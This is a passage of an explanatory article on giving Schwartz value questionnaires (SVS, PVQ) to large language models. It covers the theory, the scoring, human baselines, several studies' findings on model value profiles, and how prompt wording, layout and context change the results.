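# Schwartz value questionnaires given to language models

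## Schwartz's theory, its questionnaires and how a model is made to answer them

Schwartz value questionnaires measure what people consider important in life, such as helping those close to them, being wealthy or keeping the customs of their religion. Shalom H. Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, based them on a theory of human values that he set out in 1992 and that researchers have since tested in more than 80 countries. Since about 2022, researchers have also given the questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can fill in a questionnaire much as a person can, but it is less clear what its answers measure, because Schwartz designed the questionnaires for respondents who have bodily needs, belong to groups and have a life to guide.

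For Schwartz, a value is a broad goal that serves as a guiding principle in a person's life, applies across situations and matters more to some people than to others. Schwartz (2022) separates values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. For example, concern for equality is a value, whereas disapproval of a certain tax is an attitude. People also order their values by importance. Almost any act promotes some values and works against others, and Schwartz argues that this trade-off guides behaviour, so a value's influence depends on how important it is relative to the person's other values.

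### The ten values and the circle

Schwartz derives his list of ten basic values from three requirements of human existence: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of groups. Because every society faces these requirements, he expects people everywhere to recognise the values. The ten values fall into four groups called higher-order values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, define them roughly as follows.

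| Higher-order value | Basic value | Goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Tolerance, concern, nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Caring, dependability |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social rules | Rules, interpersonal |
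| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal, societal |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement and openness to change | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
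| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought, action |

The last column comes from *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), in which Schwartz, Demirutku and colleagues divided the same range of motivations into 19 narrower values and tested the division on 6,059 people from 10 countries. Six of the ten basic values were split into two or three parts, and four stayed whole. The other two of the 19 values are new and lie on borders between groups. Humility, the recognition of one's own insignificance in the larger scheme of things, is between conservation and self-transcendence, and face, the protection of one's public image, is between self-enhancement and conservation.

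Schwartz's main claim is about how the values relate to one another, which he shows by arranging them in a circle. The order is self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition, benevolence, and universalism, which sits next to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motive, so a single act can serve both. A trip abroad, for example, may offer both novelty and pleasure. Values on opposite sides conflict, as power does with universalism and benevolence, stimulation with security, and hedonism with tradition. Conformity and tradition share one wedge because they have the same broad goal, and tradition is on the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly with the values opposite.

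Researchers draw the borders between values for convenience. Schwartz and Cieciuch compare the circle of values to a colour wheel, in which each hue shades into the next and a researcher can make as many divisions as the work needs. The theory specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them.

Psychologists call such an arrangement a circumplex. The priorities that people give to neighbouring values should correlate positively, and those for opposite values negatively. Correlations with an outside variable should also change steadily around the circle. Religiosity, for example, usually correlates most strongly with tradition, and the relation weakens in both directions around the circle until hedonism. To check the order, researchers use multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places values on a plane so that strongly correlated values lie close together. When Schwartz and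 Cieciuch pooled their 49 cultural groups, all 19 values fell in the predicted order. Taken separately, all 49 groups matched the pooled map closely on its first dimension, but only 40 did on its second, where the samples from Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match. The human pattern that researchers look for in language models' answers is therefore strong but not perfect.

### The questionnaires

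The older instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists 57 abstract values, each with a short explanation in brackets. "Equality" is an item for universalism and "wealth" an item for power. Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their life, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not at all important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Before rating, they read through a list and choose their most and least important values, which serve as anchors for the rest. A researcher who gives a model the items one at a time omits this part of the instrument.

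The SVS worked less well with adolescents and with people who had little schooling, so Schwartz and his colleagues developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which never uses the word "value". Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" (an example for conformity), and judge how much each person is like them. This wording is meant to focus respondents on what the person described wants, which is all they know about that person. If they were asked how much they are like the person, they may start thinking about their own other characteristics.

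The PVQ exists in several lengths. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares three of them with the SVS. The reliability figure in the table is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when scores on the items for one value rise and fall together across respondents.

| | SVS | PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 | PVQ-RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 57 | 21 | 40 | 57 |
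| Form of an item | Value term with explanation | Two sentences about a person | Two sentences about a person | One sentence about a person |
| Values scored | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 or 19 |
| Mean reliability of the ten values | .61 | .57 | .64 | .77 |
| Samples in which all ten values came out distinct | 30% | 79% | 44% | 80% |

The PVQ-RR, the revised version with three items for each of the 19 refined values, does best on both measures. The 79% for the PVQ-21 somewhat overstates how well that version performs, because its samples came from the European Social Survey, each with more than 1,000 respondents from relatively developed countries. Schwartz notes that larger and richer samples separate the values better.

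Wording and numbering also differ between versions, and both can cause errors in a study of models. The PVQ-21 often numbers its answers backwards. The German form described in *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* runs from 1 for "very much like me" to 6 for "not like me at all", so a researcher has to reverse the numbers to make a high score mean high importance. The European Social Survey, which supplied most of the data for the PVQ-21, has used a 20-item scale since its 2025–26 round. Each item is a single sentence without gendered pronouns, for example "It is important to this person never to violate rules or regulations". Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe this scale in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* and warn that scores from the two scales are not directly comparable, so a model's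 answers to the new items need to be compared with new human data.

The PVQ-RR offers six answers: 1 is "not like me at all", 2 is "not like me", 3 is slight likeness, 4 is "moderately like me", 5 is "like me" and 6 is "very much like me". Four of these express likeness and only two express unlikeness. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that people tend to regard it as socially desirable to find values important, so most answers fall on the "like me" side and the scale needs finer steps there. Respondents also used the positive side more in pretests with other layouts. The scale has no neutral midpoint, and an answer of 3 already means some likeness, although it is in the lower half of the numbers.

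### From ratings to a value profile

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything and others are sparing. To remove this difference, researchers centre the scores: they take a respondent's mean rating for a value and subtract that respondent's mean over all items. In symbols, with *m* for the mean of the items that measure value *v* and *M* for the mean of all the items,

centred score of *v* = *m*(*v*) − *M*.

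Two hypothetical people fill in the PVQ-RR. The first has a mean of 4.33 over all 57 items. The second rates every item one point lower, so their mean is 3.33.

| Value | First person, raw mean | Second person, raw mean | Centred score of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | 5.67 | 4.67 | +1.33 |
| Self-direction–thought | 5.33 | 4.33 | +1.00 |
| Security–personal | 4.67 | 3.67 | +0.33 |
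| Tradition | 4.00 | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Power–dominance | 2.33 | 1.33 | −2.00 |

The raw scores make the second person look less committed to every value, but the two people's centred scores are identical. Together, these centred scores make up the value profile they share. A negative centred score does not mean that a person rejects the value. The first person's raw score of 4.00 for tradition corresponds to "moderately like me", and the centred score is negative only because other values matter more to that person.

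Now suppose a third respondent answers 5 to all 57 items. The mean for every value equals the overall mean of 5, so all 19 centred scores are zero and the respondent has no profile. The scores cannot show whether the respondent cares a great deal about everything or just ticked the same box each time. This matters for language models because a model that agrees with every agreeable-sounding portrait produces high raw scores but almost no information about its priorities.

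Schwartz bases centring on his theory that behaviour depends on the trade-offs between values, so a researcher should measure their relative importance, as Borg and Bardi quote him. On the PVQ-RR, where each value has the same number of items, the 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), therefore distinguishes analyses that should use centred scores from those that should not.

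### What people answer

The usual human baseline for the PVQ-RR comes from the same study by Schwartz and Cieciuch, who assembled answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020. They computed each group's mean centred scores and then, for each value, the median of the 49 group means. Benevolence–caring came first at +0.79 and benevolence–dependability second at +0.73. The two self-direction values followed at about +0.6, and universalism–concern was at +0.50. Tradition (−0.72), power–resources (−1.33) and power–dominance (−1.40) came last.

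People in most places rank benevolence high and power low, so a model that does the same does not differ from people in that respect. It could still differ in, for example, the size of the gap between its highest and lowest values, or where it places a value like universalism–nature (protecting the environment), which has a median of only −0.11 among the human groups.

The order of the values varies between populations. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, collected PVQ-RR answers from 9,590 people in China and found that societal security ranked first, whereas it ranks seventh in the medians across the 49 groups. The two power values again ranked last.

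Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against treating their medians as norms. Most of their groups were convenience samples, and the data failed a test of scalar invariance, which checks whether a given level of a value leads to the same ratings in every group. Without scalar invariance, a difference between two groups' averages may reflect different habits of answering. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications and give the same caution about nearly all personality measures. It applies at least as strongly to comparisons with a language model, whose ratings may be produced quite differently. The percentiles that Schwartz and Cieciuch publish describe the means of whole groups. Individuals differ from one another more than group means do, so a model can fall outside the range of the groups and still answer like many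 people.

Some of the 19 scores are also unreliable in humans. Mean reliability was 0.70 across the 19 values but 0.58 for personal security and 0.47 for humility, so a surprising humility score from a model is weak evidence of anything.

### Putting the questions to a model

Researchers give the questionnaires to models at different stages of training. A base model has learned only to continue text. A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A reasoning model is a chat model that developers have trained to write a chain of thought before it answers.

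The simplest method is to send a model the items with instructions and read the number it writes. Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, did this in August 2023 with four chat models: Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because they did not assume that the models had values of their own, they added a preamble telling each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style. The model then rated, from 1 to 6, how well each statement reflected the style its creators had wanted. The team gave each model the full PVQ-RR ten times, averaged the results and centred them as for a human respondent.

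People who fill in the PVQ rate how much a portrait resembles them, whereas these models rated how well it matched their makers' intentions, and the way a question is asked can change the answers. The exact wording of the items is also uncertain, because the team describes the 57-item PVQ-RR but the two sample items in its article have the two-sentence form of the older versions. Since a chat model usually picks each word partly at random, the ten runs show how stable one model's answers are under that randomness, not how a population of models would differ.

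The other method uses probabilities in place of written answers. At every step a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The researcher presents an item in such a way that the next token should be a digit, reads off the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6, and either takes the most probable digit or calculates an average weighted by probability:

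expected rating = Σ *k* · *p*(*k*) / Σ *p*(*k*), for *k* from 1 to 6.

If a model gives the answer 3 a probability of 10%, with 40% for 4, 35% for 5 and 15% for 6, its most probable answer is 4 and its expected rating is 4.55. A written answer would not show the difference between this model and one that gives 4 a probability of 99%.

Comparing probabilities is especially suitable for base models, because a base model may continue a questionnaire with another question instead of an answer, but it still assigns a probability to each digit. The method can mislead with chat models. Their most probable opening may be a disclaimer about being an AI, which leaves little probability for the digits, and the most probable digit may not be the one the model would eventually write. With reasoning models, the result can also depend on whether the probabilities are measured before or after the chain of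 thought. The method requires access to the probabilities, so it cannot be used when a company supplies only finished text.

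## The value profile that models report

In an early study of a language model's values, *Who is GPT-3?* (2022), Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg explored the personality, values and demographics of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues cite the study as evidence of bias in all three. Finding out which parts of a value profile language models have in common requires giving several models the same items, as Hadar-Shoval and colleagues did with four chat models in August 2023.

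### Four chat models in August 2023

The team left each model on its default settings and gave it ten questionnaires, each in a separate tab so that the model would not see its earlier answers. They then compared each model's average centred scores with Schwartz and Cieciuch's human medians.

All four models scored above the human median on universalism and below it on achievement, power and face, although for one model some of these differences fell just short of statistical significance. Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4 also scored above the median on self-direction, but GPT-3.5 did not. Security scores were mostly low, but GPT-3.5 did not score below people on societal security. On benevolence and conformity, some models scored above the median and others below it. The abstract reports high self-direction and low security for all four models, omitting the exceptions for GPT-3.5.

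A model can score above the human median on a value and still rank other values higher. For example, the human median for universalism–nature is slightly below zero, so a model with a centred score of +0.2 would be above it but could still score higher on several other values. People and models both rank power last, but models give it an even lower score.

The size of these differences is harder to judge, because Hadar-Shoval and colleagues present them as *t* values. For each value, they divided the gap between a model and the human median by the uncertainty of the model's mean:

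*t* = (model's mean − human median) / (*s* / √*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation across runs and *n* is the number of runs, here 10. After a correction for the number of tests, they treated any *t* beyond ±2.53 as significant. Suppose that one model scores 0.2 above the median with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its *t* is 6.3. A second model scores 0.5 above the median, but its runs vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and its *t* is only 2.0. The first model passes the test and the second fails, although the second is further from the human median. A chat model that repeats nearly the same ratings each time will therefore differ "significantly" from people on almost every value.

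The test also treats the human median as a fixed point, although the 49 groups vary around it. A model can therefore differ from the median and still resemble many human groups. To find out whether a model is unusual, a researcher would need to compare it with the spread of the groups, for example by checking whether it falls outside the middle half.

Within these limits, the profiles were stable. Cronbach's alpha for the ten basic values ranged from .74 for tradition to .97 for stimulation, mostly above the average for people who fill in the PVQ-RR. However, the comparison favours the models because the team calculated alpha over 40 questionnaires that came from only four models. If one model consistently rates the stimulation items high and another consistently rates them low, the items rise and fall together and alpha is high, even though there are few independent respondents. The high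 figures therefore mainly show that each model rates the items for one value similarly. A discriminant analysis, which looks for the combinations of scores that best separate known groups, gave a similar result, with two combinations capturing over 99% of the separation between the four models. Each model thus had a recognisable profile of its own in August 2023.

The team also ran every model ten more times with a slightly reworded preamble and got very similar answers. But in both versions they asked about the creators' intentions, and a model may answer that its makers wanted it to be tolerant and not domineering because companies describe their products that way. The high universalism and low power scores could come from such descriptions, whether or not the same priorities guide the model's other answers.

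To test whether the profile was related to models' other answers, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues wrote two dilemmas about mental health care. One required a choice between universalism and power, and the other between self-direction and tradition. Each model answered each dilemma ten times, and all 80 answers favoured universalism or self-direction. The researchers take this as evidence that the value profile predicts what a model will choose.

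The dilemmas are a weak test of that claim, because someone who knew only how people rank these values would have predicted all 80 answers correctly. Like the models, people put self-direction far above tradition, and universalism–concern far above both power values. A stricter test would set benevolence against another value, since the models' profiles differed on benevolence, and check whether their choices differed in the same way.

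Hadar-Shoval and colleagues describe the four profiles as liberal and typical of modern Western cultures. They suspect that the training data, the developers' choices and user feedback all over-represent that outlook, and they worry about the effect on patients. For example, a model that puts self-direction far above tradition might encourage a patient's independence and neglect the role of family and community. They could not test their explanation for the profiles, since all four models came from American companies. A model from another country would at least provide a contrast.

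### A Chinese model beside two American ones

In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave the PVQ-40 to Google's Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company. He expected DeepSeek to rate self-transcendence higher and self-enhancement lower than the other two, reasoning that Chinese culture is more collectivist. The models received the questionnaire's usual instruction, so they were rating themselves rather than their makers' intentions.

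Segerer analysed the raw, uncentred ratings with an ordinal regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a higher rating. The baseline was Gemini's ratings of the openness items, which here include hedonism. The table converts his main coefficients into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a higher rating double, and a 95% interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no effect.

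| Effect | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence items, against openness items | 3.5 | 2.0 to 6.7 |
| Self-enhancement items, against openness items | 0.61 | 0.32 to 1.1 |
| Conservation items, against openness items | 1.0 | 0.64 to 1.6 |
| ChatGPT, against Gemini | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Extra effect for DeepSeek on self-transcendence items | 1.4 | 0.49 to 4.1 |
| Extra effect for DeepSeek on self-enhancement items | 0.12 | 0.005 to 0.91 |

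Self-transcendence items received clearly higher ratings than openness items, including from DeepSeek. Contrary to the hypothesis, DeepSeek did not rate self-transcendence items reliably higher than the other models did. It rated power and achievement much lower, but the interval for that effect is so wide that the data are consistent with anything from a slight reduction to an almost total rejection. Segerer does not report the number of runs. One run of each model would yield only 120 ratings, which may be why the estimate is so imprecise.

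DeepSeek's written explanations cast doubt on the cultural interpretation of its low scores. In reply to an item about impressing others, it wrote, "I don't have personal goals, ambitions, or the desire to impress others." Gemini also denied any such desire, but it reasoned that its developers and users judge its performance and answered "a little like me". The two models described themselves similarly but gave different ratings. Segerer acknowledges that DeepSeek's ratings may come from a decision about how an AI should talk about itself rather than from its training data.

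If so, a model may answer "not like me" to a portrait of someone ambitious because it denies having any ambitions, whereas a person who gives that answer means that other goals matter more. The model could do the same for portraits of people who want excitement or pleasure. DeepSeek's ratings of the openness items were indeed well below those of the other two models, while the three models' conservation ratings were closer together. Centring would not remove the problem, because the denials would affect some values more than others. The preamble used by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues partly avoids it, since a model can judge what its makers wanted without claiming to want anything itself.

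The earlier results also count against a purely cultural explanation. All four American models from 2023 scored below the human median on power and achievement, so low self-enhancement is not unique to a Chinese model. It does not set Chinese people apart either, since the large Chinese sample of Wang and colleagues ranked the power values last, as most populations do. Separating the effect of culture from that of individual companies' practices would require comparing several models from each country.

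### Thirty models and the older questionnaire

For *Do AI Models Have Values?*, Zhang and Han (2026) gave the full 57-item SVS to 30 models from ten developers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes Zhang and Han's design in a comparison of such instruments. The models answered only with a number on the nine-point scale, in repeated trials. Six of them also answered in Chinese. Zhang and Han collected more than 50,000 observations in all. If each is one answer to one item, that is about 24 complete questionnaires for every combination of model and language.

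The design improves on earlier ones by including models from ten developers, so it can show whether models from the same company resemble each other more than they resemble competitors' models. It also includes a Chinese version of the questionnaire, so it can separate the effect of the questions' language from the effect of the model's origin. Segerer could not do this with only one Chinese model.

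Because the SVS names the values, a respondent can easily see which answer sounds better, and a model trained to give answers that people prefer may be especially likely to choose it. Requiring models to answer with a number keeps disclaimers out of the data, but it also removes the explanations that made DeepSeek's low ratings understandable.

### World Values Survey answers scored as Schwartz values

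*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest set of models, 106 in total, of which 23 were closed and 83 open. It used 242 items from the World Values Survey rather than any of Schwartz's questionnaires. The survey asks people in many countries about religion, politics, the economy and social life. The study compared the models with about 95,000 people who answered the survey's seventh wave, held between 2017 and 2022.

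Each model answered all 242 items in each of 625 invented situations, or about 150,000 questions per model. The situations cover every combination of four features (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy), each at five levels.

To turn the answers into Schwartz values, Zhang and colleagues marked each item as evidence for a value, evidence against it or neither. In slightly simplified form, their formula is

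score of *v* = Σ *w*(*q*, *v*) · *r*(*q*, *v*),

where the sum runs over all 242 items. The weight *w* is +1 if item *q* counts for value *v*, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it is unrelated. The term *r* is the model's answer, averaged by probability and converted to the scale for that value. An item can count towards several values at once. The team scored the human respondents on the same ten values, so that every person and every model has a position in one ten-dimensional space.

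Most models were far from the human centre of that space. The average human distance from the global human mean was 0.527, and 20 of the 22 models whose profiles the team list individually were further away than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest at 1.505, GPT-5 was at 0.974 and Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.608. Two small Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent were closer than the human average. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

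The values rank in a different order than in any of the questionnaire studies. Stimulation came first in 11 of the 22 listed models, achievement in five, self-direction in three, universalism in two and hedonism in one. Benevolence never came first and was in the top three for only six models. Stimulation came first in nine of the 12 closed models, but six of those nine are OpenAI models, which probably share much of their training.

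Zhang and colleagues also sorted the human respondents into five clusters. They emphasise that most leading models are closest to the rarest cluster, which makes up 10.5% of people and combines high stimulation, power and self-direction. In their list, nine of the 12 closed models are closest to this cluster, but only one of the ten open models is. They suggest that training and human feedback amplify whatever sounds most positive, and so push models towards a socially approved extreme. But it is hard to see why training a helpful assistant would make stimulation its first value, or why half of the listed models would have hedonism among their top three.

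Another possible explanation is the scoring. World Values Survey items mostly measure opinions, which Schwartz would call attitudes, and someone has to decide which value each opinion expresses. For example, agreement that individuals, rather than the government, should be responsible for their own livelihood could count towards self-direction or achievement, or against universalism. The ranking of the values depends partly on many such decisions. Didenko and colleagues raise a related problem, arguing that scores from different theories of values cannot be placed on one scale.

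The human results show that the scoring changes the order of the values. In the global human profile of Zhang and colleagues, universalism comes first, power second and conformity third. On the PVQ-RR, people in most places rank power low, and differences between the samples are unlikely to explain such a large difference in rank. If the mapping can move power from last place to second for people, it can also reorder a language model's values.

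Some of the ten scores probably rest on very few items. Later in the study, Zhang and colleagues measured how far prompts and training could move the scores of two small models. Every shift in stimulation was a multiple of 0.125, and every shift in power was close to a multiple of one-sixth, while the other values moved in much finer steps. Scores would move in such coarse steps if they were determined by only one or two items with a few answer options. A model's first place for stimulation may then depend on its answer to a single question.

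The formula also has no centring step, so a respondent who agrees with many statements will score high on any value with mostly positive weights. The top three values may partly reflect this tendency to agree.

The same doubts apply to the finding that models are more uniform than people. For 11 of the listed models, the answers varied less than those of any national population. But a model's spread comes from one respondent answering the same items in different situations, and one person who took the survey 625 times would probably also vary less than a whole country. The distance between a model and the human mean does not have this problem, and it accounts for about 92% of the gap the team found. However, it depends on the item mapping and on the invented situations, which the human respondents never saw.

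GPT-4o's value profile differed between two studies. On the PVQ-40, the model gave its highest ratings to self-transcendence, the group that contains benevolence and universalism. In Zhang and colleagues' data, its top three values were stimulation, universalism and achievement. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but the difference in results is more likely due to their different instruments.

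### Which parts of the profile recur

The table shows the three available profiles. "High" and "low" mean different things in each column because Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compare models with people, Segerer compares groups of items with the openness items, and Zhang and colleagues rank the values within each model. In the last column, a value is high if it ranks in the top three for more than half of the 22 listed models, mixed if it ranks there for six to 11, and low if it ranks there for two or fewer. A dash means that the researchers state no common direction.

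| Value | Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (4 models, PVQ-RR) | Segerer (3 models, PVQ-40) | Zhang and colleagues (22 listed models, World Values Survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | High | High | Mixed (8) |
| Benevolence | Mixed | High | Mixed (6) |
| Conformity | Mixed | Same as openness | Low (2) |
| Tradition | – | Same as openness | Low (0) |
| Security | Low, except societal security in GPT-3.5 | Same as openness | Low (0) |
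| Power | Low | Low in DeepSeek | Low (1) |
| Achievement | Low | Low in DeepSeek | Mixed (11) |
| Hedonism | – | Reference group | Mixed (11) |
| Stimulation | – | Reference group | High (15) |
| Self-direction | High, except in GPT-3.5 | Reference group | High (12) |

The most consistent result is low power, which appears in all three columns even though people rank power high under Zhang and colleagues' item mapping. On Schwartz's own questionnaires, low power mostly matches the human ranking, and only the 2023 comparison indicates that models place it even lower than people do. Self-direction is high in two of the columns, and people also place it near the top. Segerer found that models put self-transcendence first, but he had no human respondents to compare them with. An average person who filled in the PVQ-40 would probably produce the same result, because the two benevolence values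 lead the human ranking and universalism–concern is not far behind.

Universalism is the best candidate for a real difference between models and people, because all four models of 2023 scored above the human median on it. But those models are now more than three years old, and they were given a preamble that asked about their makers' intentions. Security may be another difference. Models' security scores were mostly below the human median in 2023, and security is not among the top three values of any model that Zhang and colleagues list, though their mapping also leaves it out of the human top three.

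The remaining values vary with the model or the instrument. The four models of 2023 differed on benevolence, and Segerer reports only the higher-order group that combines benevolence with universalism, so his analysis cannot separate the two. Achievement was below the human median on the PVQ-RR in 2023, but it is among the top three values for half the models scored from World Values Survey items. Stimulation is high only under that scoring, and the result may depend on one or two questions.

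## How the way of asking changes the answers

Researchers who give a Schwartz questionnaire to a model must make choices that the instructions for people don't cover, such as whether to send all the items at once, how to label the answers and what the model should read beforehand. Several research groups have varied these choices, mostly with models from 2023 and 2024. Some changes had little effect on the scores, but others produced profiles of the same model that barely resembled each other.

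### Instructions, layout and wording

In 2023, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues used a preamble that asked about the personality a model's creators wanted, and GPT-4 produced a distinct profile. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave GPT-4 and five other models the same questionnaire with the usual question of how much the person described is "like you". GPT-4's order of values then correlated only very weakly with the human order. With this question, models tended either to give almost the same answers in every run or to rate the items for the same value inconsistently. The contrast between the studies suggests that the instruction matters, but it does not measure the effect, because the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4 and different settings. To measure it, a researcher would have to give both instructions to the same version of a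 model.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses another instruction for psychological scales, which tells the model to answer as the current AI model, from its "usual stable tendencies" and without role-play, and to write N/A if an item has no stable counterpart in an AI. The N/A option could distinguish a model that denies having ambitions, as DeepSeek R1 did, from one that ranks ambition low. But it complicates centring. If a model skips the items on pleasure and excitement, its overall mean covers fewer values than a person's, so the centred scores are no longer directly comparable.

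Rozen and colleagues normally sent all 57 items in one prompt. With two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, they also presented the items in sequence and asked for an answer after each one. The layout significantly affected how closely the larger model's ranking matched the human one under the plain instruction (*p* = .004). The effect was not significant for the smaller model under value anchoring, in which the prompt tells the model to answer as a person who holds one stated value (*p* = .203). Neither layout consistently produced a closer match to the human ranking.

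The layout also affects what agreement between items means. A model given the whole questionnaire at once can match each new rating to its earlier ones, so three similar ratings for benevolence may show only that the later ratings followed the first. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* by asking each item separately, without the model's other answers in the prompt.

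Didenko and colleagues also shuffled the answer options 50 times, because language models favour certain labels whatever the content. They cite a test by Zheng and colleagues (2024) in which LLaMA-30B answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a balanced set. It chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Zheng and colleagues traced the bias mostly to the letters and less to the order of the options.

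A bias toward one answer option can change a model's value profile. For example, a model that would otherwise rate benevolence 5 and power 2 might pick option A a quarter of the time, regardless of the item.

| | Benevolence | Power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label bias | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| A always means 1 | 4.00 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| A means a random rating from 1 to 6 | 4.63 | 2.38 | 2.25 |

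Shuffling stops the bias from pushing all the ratings towards one end of the scale, but the gap between the values shrinks just as much, and centring does not restore it. A model with a strong label bias will therefore seem to have weaker priorities than you would infer from its other answers, even after 50 shuffles.

Many versions of the PVQ describe a man to male respondents and a woman to female ones, so researchers must choose which form to give a model. Pellert and colleagues (2024) addressed gendered item wording in *AI Psychometrics*, where they gave psychological inventories to language models. Later teams have mostly avoided choosing one form. Rozen and colleagues used the male form in half of their runs and the female form in the other half, then pooled the results. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) rewrites the items with "they" and "them".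 Both methods keep one gender from dominating, but neither shows how much the wording changes the scores.

The evidence on how the language of the questions affects the answers comes mainly from studies of other theories of values. In a 2025 study, Didenko and colleagues gave six models scenarios based on Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions in five languages. A single model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers did within one language. Their later benchmark, GYROval, uses two dimensions from the World Values Survey, and 11 models answered its 224 distinct scenarios in both English and Russian. The models' rankings in the two languages agreed more than chance would predict. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they differ in theory, items and models. For Schwartz's questionnaires, the closest counterpart is the Chinese version of the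 SVS that Zhang and Han gave to six models.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 it picks the most probable one, so a model that gives 40% probability to the answer 4 and 35% to the answer 5 will write 4 nearly every time. Rozen and colleagues ran each prompt 300 times at each of two temperatures, 0 and 0.7. When GPT-4 answered under a person's title and surname, no centred score differed by more than 0.10 between the two settings. With the same kind of prompt, Gemini Pro's score for benevolence–caring fell from +1.56 at 0 to −0.10 at 0.7, and the value dropped from third place to thirteenth. Under value anchoring, however, none of Gemini Pro's scores changed by more than 0.16. The effect of temperature thus depends on the model and the rest of the prompt, so a check on one combination is weak evidence about another.

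### What the model reads beforehand

Kovač and colleagues tested in 2023 whether material unrelated to values also changes the answers. They used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. In one experiment, GPT-4 played a human user who chatted with GPT-3.5 about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke, and whose last message was an item from the PVQ. In another, the item was formatted as chat, as a configuration file or as computer code. In a third, the item followed a Wikipedia paragraph about a style of music. Conversation topic and text format each significantly affected all ten values, and the music paragraphs affected every value except power.

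The study measures the changes with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. Power was 5.86 standard deviations higher when the question came as C++ code than when it came as chat. The largest change the study found in comparable human research was 0.53, both between the ages of 20 and 28 and after a text meant to promote benevolence. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the human spread is between individuals, while the other is between 50 option orders given to one model and is probably much narrower. The same half-point shift gives a *d* of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, and 5 if it is 0.1.

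A correlation between two profiles avoids this problem. Psychologists call it ipsative, or within-person, stability, and for a model it can be called within-model stability. If *s*(*v*, *c*) is the score for value *v* in context *c*, then

within-model stability = correlation of *s*(*v*, *c*₁) with *s*(*v*, *c*₂) across the ten values.

It is 1 if the values keep the same relative scores in both contexts and about 0 if one profile does not help predict the other. The table gives the average over the 50 option orders.

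| Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|
| Conversation about grammar, against one about a poem | 0.90 |
| Conversation about grammar, against one about a joke | 0.40 |
| Chat, against configuration file | 0.86 |
| Chat, against C++ code | 0.05 |
| Paragraph on heavy metal, against jazz | 0.92 |
| Paragraph on gospel, against heavy metal | 0.77 |
| People aged 10 to 12, after three months | 0.83 |
| People aged 20, after eight years | 0.59 |

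The music paragraphs changed individual scores but left the profile mostly intact. A joke changed the profile more than a person's profile changes over eight years of early adulthood, and code removed almost all of it. The code result may partly reflect a failure at the task. The median correlation between chat and C++ was exactly 0.00, as it would be if the model often gave every value the same score, leaving no profile to compare. The joke result is harder to dismiss, because people ask chatbots to write jokes every day.

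### Stability by model family

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, extended the test to 21 models from six families. After a short conversation on one of five topics, each model answered the PVQ-40. The team measured within-model stability for models without an assigned role. They then told the models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real-world personas, and measured rank-order stability:

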